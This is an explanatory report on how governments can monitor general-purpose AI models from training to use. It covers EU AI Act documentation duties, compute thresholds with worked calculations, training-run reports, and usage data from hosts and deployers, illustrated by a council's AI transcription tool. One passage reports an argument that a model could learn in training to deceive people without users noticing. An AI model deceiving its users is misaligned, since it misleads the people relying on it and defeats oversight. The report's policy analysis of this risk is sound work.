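# Government monitoring of general-purpose AI models from training to use

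## How a model gets from training to users, and who holds the records

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is trained on broad data so that it can do many tasks and serve as the base of many products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One company trains the model, others build it into chatbots, coding tools or medical software, and banks, hospitals and councils use those products. Government monitoring means that public authorities repeatedly collect the same measurements of these models, in a common format, to see what changes. One company holds the information about a model's training, but information about its use is spread across many organisations, often in different countries, so a government has to decide where in this chain to look.

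EU law distinguishes AI models from the systems built with them. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An AI system is the complete working product, which takes inputs and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A GPT model becomes part of a system, such as ChatGPT, only when somebody adds an interface and servers to run it on. *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for the distinction, which also determines who enforces the rules. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for models, while national market surveillance authorities check systems on sale or in use.

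The company that trains a model is its developer, which EU law calls the model's provider. A host runs the model on its servers, a downstream provider builds a product on a model it did not train, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer.

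### From a training run to a council's case files

Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a December 2025 record on the UK government's website, shows nearly all of one such chain. Adult social care staff record their conversations with residents. Magic Notes, a product of the company Beam, transcribes the audio with speech models and summarises the transcript with a large language model from OpenAI. A social worker corrects the summary and pastes it into the council's case management system. The record identifies OpenAI but not the version of the language model, so nobody could use it to look up OpenAI's tests of that version.

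A model starts with a training run, the long computation in which it learns from data. At this stage the developer holds nearly all the information about the model. *Annex XI* of the AI Act lists what developers offering a model in the EU must record: the architecture, the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), the origin of the training data, how they selected and cleaned that data, the amount of computation, the training time and the energy used. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this duty begins with the training run and covers later changes.

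The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns this list into a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which also sets who may see each item. The AI Office can get the training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A national authority can get only the order of magnitude, and a company that builds on the model does not get the figure at all. The developer keeps the form and gives the authorities items from it only when the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose.

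The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen data, such as people's preferences between answers, to make the model more useful. The developer does this before release, but other companies can do it later, which splits the records between companies. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes.

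Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, probably crossed that line. In March 2026 it launched a model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of the link from users who spotted references to Kimi, not from any official file, and Cursor then confirmed it, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A Cursor vice president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, which would mean that Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or nine times the Commission's limit.

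Before release, the developer also tests what the model can do. For the most capable models, which EU law identifies mainly by training compute, *Annex XI* requires the file to include evaluation methods and results, along with any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Sometimes a public body also holds its own test results. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that the UK and US AI Safety Institutes had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release.

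A developer may meanwhile use the model inside the company, for example to write code, and usually nobody else has a record of this. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's FAQ narrows this exclusion slightly by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

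Once a model is released, outsiders can download it or use it through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the host's servers. Companies that build on the model receive their own file, meant to help them understand its capabilities and limitations, but *Annex XII* requires little information for that purpose. The file must cover intended tasks, acceptable use, architecture, the size of inputs and outputs, and the training data in outline. It does not have to include evaluation results, so a firm in Beam's position could learn how to connect the model without learning how it performed in its developer's tests.

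From this point, different organisations hold the records. When a Newcastle social worker finishes a conversation, the audio goes to Beam's cloud servers in the UK. Beam's approved subcontractors include OpenAI and the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Beam keeps recordings, transcripts and summaries for up to 120 days, and the council keeps the final note for as long as the rules on case records require. The council also holds a data protection impact assessment, which it completed in October 2025 but had not put online when it published the record. The resident, whose care plan may depend on the note, hears about the recording at the start of the meeting and can refuse it.

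According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users generally understand best how they will use an AI product and what happens if it fails, but they may not know about weaknesses found further up the supply chain, and nobody has a complete picture of how the whole system works.

### Whose servers run the model

Whether anyone can observe a model in use depends first on whose computers it runs on. In the simplest of the common arrangements that Stein and colleagues describe, the developer also hosts the model. With ChatGPT, OpenAI trains the model, runs it and provides the application, so every request reaches OpenAI directly. Duolingo built its language course Duolingo Max on GPT-4, so learners' messages went to both Duolingo, which runs the app, and OpenAI, whose model produced the answers. OpenAI may in turn rent its servers from a cloud company.

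A cloud company can also host a model that it did not train, as Microsoft has done on its Azure servers with Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral. Usage then passes through Microsoft and the product company, and the developer does not necessarily see it. A model can also have two hosts. On the model catalogue page *FW Kimi K2.5*, Microsoft offers Moonshot's model through another hosting company, Fireworks AI, and warns that the two hosts share data and that customers must judge for themselves whether this fits their compliance duties. Cursor also reached Kimi through Fireworks, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026), so the developer, host and product company were three separate firms.

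If the model is open-weight, a product company can instead download it and run it on servers rented from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services. The product company then controls both the model and the logs. Stein and colleagues still count the cloud company as a host that processes usage data, though a cloud company that rents out bare machines may know little about what its customers run on them. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model at home, and this use is hard to count because no outside company receives the requests.

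Hosts do not necessarily read the requests they receive. Users and product companies often expect privacy, but a host may still analyse the traffic in anonymous form for safety or commercial reasons. Each party could also tell a government different things. Hosts usually know how much customers use a model, and in which sectors and regions. Product companies know what people use it for, such as therapy or screening CVs. No one in the chain naturally records the effects on people, and Stein and colleagues would look for these effects in incident reports, surveys of those affected and figures on employment or income.

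### How the question arose

Before ChatGPT was released, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own capacity to monitor AI systematically. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, an AI developer. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing this over time to show changes.

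Whittlestone and Clark use facial recognition as an example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that their performance varied by gender and skin type. A year later the US standards institute NIST published tests of more than a hundred systems. Both audits covered a single point in time, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously because companies keep updating their systems.

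They argued that governments should watch both systems already in society and new capabilities still on the way. In 2021 much of the evidence for both was public, such as research papers, benchmark scores, and products that a government could buy and test. They could therefore write that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect, though they allowed that industry might share confidential information about security threats.

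Two years later there was less to read. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a British study with support from a UK government department, took over the 2021 definitions almost unchanged but went further on access. It suggested that the law could oblige developers to disclose information about systems above some level of risk. It also asked directly how a government can monitor foundation models across both development and deployment. Hundreds of products may rest on one model, and if the regulator of each sector examined that model separately, the companies would face overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands. (The institute's own suggestion was a central body.)

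The Ada Lovelace Institute also distinguishes *ex ante* checks, which take effect before an AI system reaches users, from *ex post* checks, which take effect afterwards. A single-purpose product has one launch date that separates the two. A general-purpose model has several, because OpenAI releases the model, Beam builds it into Magic Notes, and the council then switches the product on. A check made before the council switches on Magic Notes may therefore come long after OpenAI released the model.

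### The two stages side by side

With the model's release as the dividing line, the two stages differ in six ways that matter to an authority.

| | The model in training | The model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | One developer, sometimes with a cloud company | Hosts, product companies and deployers, possibly thousands |
| What an authority observes | An artefact and its abilities | A context and its effects |
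| Timing | A run of weeks or months, then tests | Years, and some effects show late |
| Existing records | A technical file with set contents | Logs, contracts, assessments and case files in many formats |
| Confidentiality owed to | Mainly the developer | Users, affected people and business customers |
| Legal reach | The developer is often abroad | The deployer is usually within reach, the host and product company perhaps not |

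Even one public service can involve many parties. In Britain, 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, according to CARE (2026), a charity reporting on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. A regulator studying how these tools behave in practice would have to request files from all 85, and might not find the right person to ask. The same research drew on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils, and Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that they differed widely on who is responsible for oversight.

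That research also shows why effects have to be observed separately. CARE lists false details, "gibberish" and, in some cases, mistaken warnings of suicidal thoughts in people's official records. A test before release can estimate how often a model's summaries contain errors, but it cannot show whether an error reached a particular person's file or what a social worker did about it. Average accuracy can also obscure differences between speakers. Beam reports 98% accuracy in transcription, yet Newcastle City Council names people with strong accents or atypical language as at particular risk of a wrong record.

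How a model was used becomes harder to investigate as time passes. Suppose a Newcastle resident finds a mistake in her notes six months after the conversation. Beam will have deleted the audio, and the council will have only the notes as edited by a social worker, so nobody can check them against what she said. The developer, by contrast, must keep its technical file up to date throughout the model's life.

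The law has so far done more to create records about models than about their use. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to log events automatically. *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, though the vendor may hold the logs of a hosted product. Employers that screen job applicants with AI do not have this duty yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponing it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for such uses, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Developers of new models have had documentation duties since August 2025, but free and open-source models outside the most capable class are exempt, so some of those may have no documentation.

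A developer's file contains trade secrets, and the AI Act binds the authorities that receive it to confidentiality. Records of use also contain private information about other people. The Newcastle recordings, for example, can include a resident's health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, criminal record and finances, and Beam's subcontractors may process the recordings only for this project. If a regulator asked OpenAI about the council's traffic, the request would involve OpenAI's promises to Beam, Beam's promises to the council and the council's duties to the resident.

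Borders affect monitoring differently at each stage. A British authority can question a software firm in Britain that writes its code with Composer 2. But Cursor and Fireworks are American and Moonshot is Chinese, and the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the information powers of UK regulators often stop at the limits of UK jurisdiction. The EU uses access to its market to gain influence over foreign developers. Unless the open-source exemption applies, a developer outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there.

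Even people who accept these facts disagree about where monitoring should sit. Some would monitor developers, because a few companies make the models on which everything else depends, and a dangerous ability exists before any customer has used the model. Others would monitor uses, because harm depends on who uses a model, for what purpose and on whom, which no test before release can determine. More sceptical people want governments to collect as little as possible, because every store of trade secrets or private conversations costs money, can leak and gives the state a power that it may abuse. Others want governments to monitor both stages jointly, so that when the same fault appears in many products, somebody has the records to trace it back to the model.

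## The case for monitoring developers and training runs

The case for monitoring developers starts with how few there are compared with the organizations that use AI. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), five to ten firms in the United States build the most capable AI models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A government office could assign an official to each firm. To follow AI transcription in British social care alone, the same office would need answers from 85 councils.

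*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the case at length. Most of its 24 authors worked at universities and think tanks, but several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which the proposed rules would probably cover. The paper covers frontier models, meaning foundation models so capable that they could severely endanger public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Many AI laws apply only to particular settings, such as policing or power supply. Anderljung and colleagues consider these laws useful but insufficient, because criminals and hostile governments ignore sector rules and nobody can list in advance who will use a general model.

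### What an authority gains by starting with the developer

A large training run is hard to hide because the developer has to buy or rent thousands of specialised chips and run them for weeks or months. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can track these resources to see which companies are scaling up and to estimate roughly how big an advance the next model will be. The estimate relies on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have measured between the resources used in training and the model's performance.

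Such estimates are a poor guide to any particular skill. Average performance improves smoothly as developers add computation, but Anderljung and colleagues point to abilities that appeared quite suddenly, such as answering questions in Farsi or unscrambling words. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. An authority that wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack therefore needs test results as well as the amount of computation used, and the developer has both.

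Monitoring the developer also makes faults easier to fix. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice and may themselves be deceived. The developer can correct the model and supply the new version to all its customers. Otherwise, Beam, Duolingo and thousands of other companies would each have to find the fault and work around it.

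This works only while the developer, or a cooperative host, controls the copies. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights (the learned numbers) of its LLaMA model. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, and nobody can recall those copies. Anderljung and colleagues see the leak as a reason to start oversight earlier. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars when they wrote, but running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to make one. A thief can also take the weights before release. Anderljung and colleagues would have governments license the development of frontier models, as well as their release, if the risks grow large enough. They compare this with American rules that require experimental aircraft to have a special certificate even for test flights.

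Rules about how AI is used can also be more burdensome than rules for developers. Until March 2025, Texas legislators were considering a bill, HB 1709, that would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have covered an employer that only advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. But monitoring uses could be less burdensome than HB 1709, because an authority could ask a sample of large deployers for a few figures without making every employer write an assessment.

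### Reports on training runs

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to manage without privileged access to companies' information. By 2023 OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4, and Whittlestone was proposing that companies share such details with the government in confidence. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone asked the British government to start a voluntary pilot with the leading developers, limited to models that used an unusual amount of computation or had unusually general abilities.

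Each developer would send the government a "training run report" with a full account of the tests it had run on the model and their results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons. The report would also give the number of computing operations, the hours of chip time, the number and type of chips, where the chips are and who provides them. The government would get a first version ideally a month before training began, and fuller versions during training, before release and after it.

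Developers already have most of this information, because they test their own models and have to budget for chips. Mulani and Whittlestone thought the government could run the pilot with one policy manager and two technical experts. Three leading developers had just promised the UK early access to their models, but the reports would give officials information they could not get by using a finished model, and would arrive before the model was finished.

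Mulani and Whittlestone saw two dangers in their plan. The reports could leak to competitors or criminals, so they would let only a few trusted officials read them. Developers might also stop testing for dangerous abilities if the results could be used against them, so the government might have to promise limits on how it would use the reports, perhaps including protection from liability. The second danger is harder to remove, because a careful developer that reports a problem takes a risk that a careless one avoids. The EU has instead chosen to compel developers. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine their developers since 2 August 2026.

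### How the compute threshold works

A government that wants early reports from the makers of powerful models needs a way to identify those models before they exist. Most AI laws that set such a test use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing "systemic" risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose.

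Developers can estimate the number from two facts about a language model. One is its number of parameters, and the other is the length of its training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how the parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the resulting formula:

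training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

It suits large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The developer would pass that threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through the run.

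The guidelines also allow a developer to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one example, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would take about twelve weeks to train the 400-billion-parameter model. An official who learned from the data centre how many chips were used and on what dates could therefore roughly check the developer's figure without seeing the model.

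If another company fine-tunes this model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents, the same formula gives 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred H100 chips could do that in under six days. This amount of compute is far below the one-third share that would make the company itself a provider.

| | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
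| Fine-tuning by another company | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.07% |
| The one-third line | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 33% |

The company would need 500 times as much text to reach the threshold. The European Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training computation, instead of a fixed number, because the same amount of extra text takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

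The Commission expects few companies to cross the threshold at present, though Cursor probably has with Composer 2. This helps an authority with a small staff, because it has few companies to watch. But training on 10 billion tokens can be enough to change what a model does in a particular field, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can cause jumps in ability that nobody has accounted for. The Act's rules for models do not require anyone to document such a small modification, even if it changes the model in a way that matters to its users.

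### When a developer must notify the AI Office

A developer has to notify the Commission, which acts through the AI Office, within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips long in advance, the guidelines say they should estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model learned from an estimate a week before starting that it would pass the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by the end of the first week of a twelve-week run. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting the compute it uses, including during any later training.

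The notification has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith estimate its total at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵. The notification contains much less than the report Mulani and Whittlestone wanted. It doesn't have to include test results or the location of the chips, and the AI Office has to ask for the technical file separately.

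When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and support this with actual or forecast benchmark results. It must prove this itself and cannot rely on the safeguards it has added. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk and fine the developer.

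Some developers abroad may never go through this procedure. If a developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that second company as the model's provider. The second company is then responsible for documenting a training run that it did not carry out and may know little about.

### Where training compute misleads

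The amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that lawmakers may have to update compute thresholds very often, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

For instance, if the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two, when its developer would no longer have to notify anyone.

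As computation gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models that pass the threshold but are no longer among the best. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. The AI Office could then spend its time on ordinary models while a small, efficient and dangerous one went unreported.

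Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes it easier to stay below the threshold. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Later research suggested that models trained this way do not match the larger model's abilities, but a company can distill on a much larger scale and still stay below the threshold, because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the stronger model. They count the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is publicly available.

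For example, a developer could use the 400-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of private training text. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this would take 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on this text and 9 trillion other tokens would add 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though the smaller model was trained partly on the output of a model whose own training compute was well above that threshold.

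The third weakness is that training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. The model did better on many tasks when it had more time. By mid-2025 nearly all the leading companies had copied the approach, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly fell short of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill of the time. If a user lets the 400-billion-parameter model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the answer takes a hundred times as much computation, but the training compute in the developer's file stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

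Disputes about what to count, such as computation that a developer repeats after a failed run, seem easier to settle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles that would make it harder for companies to get around the rules without discouraging safety work. The Commission's guidelines already settle several cases. A developer that generates a hundred samples of private training text and keeps ten has to count the compute for all hundred. Developers can leave out the compute for safety tests. Clear rules can make figures comparable between companies, but they cannot restore a close link between training compute and ability.

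### Other ways to decide whom to monitor

Changing the threshold is the simplest reply, but it would help with only half of the problem. Raising it would free the AI Office from dealing with ordinary models but leave more small, capable ones unreported, and lowering it would do the reverse. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

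The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A panel of scientists can alert it to such models, and the criteria include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. In principle, this covers distilled models and small reasoning models. But somebody has to notice the model first, and the extra duties begin only when the Commission notifies the developer of its decision, by which time the model may have been on sale for months.

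Bommasani and colleagues explain why no single test is enough. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can measure a model's abilities only after training, and the effects on society show only after release. They therefore suggest that, if lawmakers use training compute at all, it may work best as a simple first filter to find developers that need a closer look. This seems its most defensible role. Flagging some harmless models is acceptable because officials can dismiss them after looking at the test results, but officials still need another test to find the models that the filter misses.

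Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous abilities themselves triggered the rules, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, just when the public depends on them to do so. They propose applying the law to companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of general AI.

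A large developer would report regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and also before major decisions that carried serious risk. Officials would no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The rules could also cover a large developer's small reasoning models, distilled copies and models used only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. They compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as companies because a bank's conduct can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

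Companies could try to avoid regulation by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and company law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. Dangerous abilities could also spread to smaller companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good plan for regulating those.

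Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of tests based on the company. A small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown, while a test based on overall size would include large companies that are only experimenting with AI. The $1 billion test leaves out those large companies because it counts only spending on AI development. But it can still miss a small company with an influential model, and as training costs fall, more companies will be able to build a powerful model for less than $1 billion.

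American states have adopted part of this approach. Three have passed laws on safety frameworks for frontier developers, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The Hoover Institution (2026) names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws that impose transparency and safety duties. California's Act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it reserves the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for developers to avoid these duties through subsidiaries. But a well-funded laboratory that has trained a powerful model and not yet sold it may have almost no revenue, so it would avoid the heavier duties when an early warning would be most useful.

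### What a developer's records leave out

Even if a government had a perfect test for choosing which developers to monitor, their training records would reveal little about who uses a model and for what. Anderljung and colleagues concede this, accepting that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on circumstances that nobody can see during development. The same ability to write persuasive text helps a company with its internal messages and a propagandist with disinformation. A model that alters photographs can serve an artist whose subject has agreed, or somebody who wants to harass the person pictured.

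In the Newcastle case, a notification to the AI Office could show how much computation OpenAI had used to train a model, and the technical file could show how often the model made mistakes in tests. Neither would show that a council used the model to summarise conversations about social care, or that a resident's file contained a false statement. When the Commission designates a model, it can consider the number of business users, which shows how widely companies have adopted the model but not what they do with it.

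Developers also learn about their models from the people who use them. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step, and one user found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to keep watching for new information after release and to repeat their risk assessments when they find something important. This requires somebody to collect information about use and pass it to the developer.

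## The case for monitoring how models are used

People who favor monitoring how models are used argue that a model's safety depends on who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024).

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick somebody into opening a harmful file or website. The email may mention a project the victim is working on and say that the deadline is close, and a manager could send the same words. The harm comes from the attachment or link, which the model isn't given when it writes the email, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can be used to check attachments and links, and the two authors think the main defences belong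 there.

Disinformation follows the same pattern. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

They also think it is easier to catch misuse afterwards than to prevent it inside the model. A model has to judge each request as it comes, whereas an investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account and may also have the finished attack as evidence of what the user intended. They would therefore require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

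The argument has exceptions, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor list themselves. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so a developer should train a model to refuse to make them. If people rely on chatbots for facts about an election, it makes sense to test the models for wrong answers. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements in either direction, since some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor would also keep tests before release and use them to warn defenders what attackers will soon be able to do, which still requires somebody to watch developers.

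### Why tests before release miss so much

Safety engineers have long assessed machines in the conditions where people will use them, which for a self-driving car include the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on general-purpose models, which typically covers dangers that do not depend on any particular application. OpenAI can test whether a model will explain how to make a bomb, but not whether it is safe for Newcastle's social workers, because at the time of testing the company does not know how they will use it.

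Tests can mislead badly even when the developer knows the intended use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool from the American company Epic that was designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. This made sepsis easy to predict in old records, but in hospitals the tool was supposed to warn doctors before they prescribed antibiotics.

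Epic's tool had one purpose and one kind of customer. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to foresee thousands of settings, and the essay argues that rules making developers responsible for the risks in each of them are impossible to meet. The authors approve of regulators focusing on use more than development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They also object to treating a whole field, such as insurance, as high-risk. An insurer may use AI to decide a claim or just to turn a scanned form into text, and an authority has to look at the task to know which.

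### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues turn this argument into a list of information a government could collect. They sort what hosts, product companies and outside observers know into three categories: integration and model use, application use (including user feedback and field tests), and incidents and impacts (including near misses).

They want governments to link complaints, hosts' figures and product companies' reports, because each is weak evidence alone. Suppose complaints suggest that a recruitment product rejects applicants with certain names. This could be one employer's problem. But if hosts' figures show that most recruitment products in the country use the same model, and product companies report that employers rarely read the CVs the model ranks lowest, employers across the country may be rejecting the same applicants for the same reason.

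Figures on use also help officials interpret the number of incidents. Suppose councils produce a million care notes with AI in one year and four million the next, and an authority receives 40 reports of false statements in those notes in the first year and 80 in the second. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per 100,000 notes. An official who saw only the reports would conclude that the tools were getting worse.

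Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, suggest that the EU could also use the figures on integration to classify a model as a systemic risk if critical industries depend heavily on it.

The data points that Stein and colleagues propose come with a drawback and a precedent for each. Five of them show the range:

| Data point | Use | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of requests by economic sector | Shows whether a critical sector depends too much on AI or on one supplier | Can reveal gaps in the market to competitors | The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI |
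| Minutes per month when a host's service is down | Helps to limit the damage from outages | Competition already gives hosts a reason to avoid outages | Britain's Financial Conduct Authority monitors the up-time of payment firms such as Visa |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Tells regulators which uses to examine first | Commercially sensitive | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors how much people use particular drugs |
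| Anonymised chats, with users' consent | Supports research on flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample because users know they are sharing | Britain's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data |
| Requests declined and accounts closed for misuse | Measures the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures | The EU's Digital Services Act requires transparency about content moderation |

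Payment monitoring is a much closer precedent for tracking downtime than for tracking chats. Downtime means much the same for an AI host as for a payment firm, and a handful of hosts could easily report it. A payment record has a few standard fields, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may include her diagnosis, her employer and her sister's name in one sentence, and removing the account name leaves those details in place.

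The misuse figures are hard to interpret even if companies report them honestly. A host that declined 10,000 requests last year and 5,000 this year may have had fewer criminals among its users, or a worse filter. An authority would have to test the filter to find out which. The sector figures look like the best place to start, provided that hosts know their customers' sectors and agree to report them. These figures contain no private conversations, and officials could use them to decide where to look next.

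### What sector regulators can already do

Much of this monitoring would fall to regulators that already oversee hospitals, banks or employers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 catalogue of regulators' tools includes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision before releasing it, sometimes with a temporary exemption from the rules. England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care, has run one on machine learning in diagnostic services. A similar trial of Magic Notes could have measured how often busy social workers overlook a mistake in a summary. OpenAI could not learn this by testing the model alone.

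But a sandbox tests only one product with one version of a model. The result may no longer hold if the developer updates the model a month later, and it doesn't show how other products that use the model work. Sandboxes also take a lot of resources to run. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 study of financial technology had significantly underestimated what they would need.

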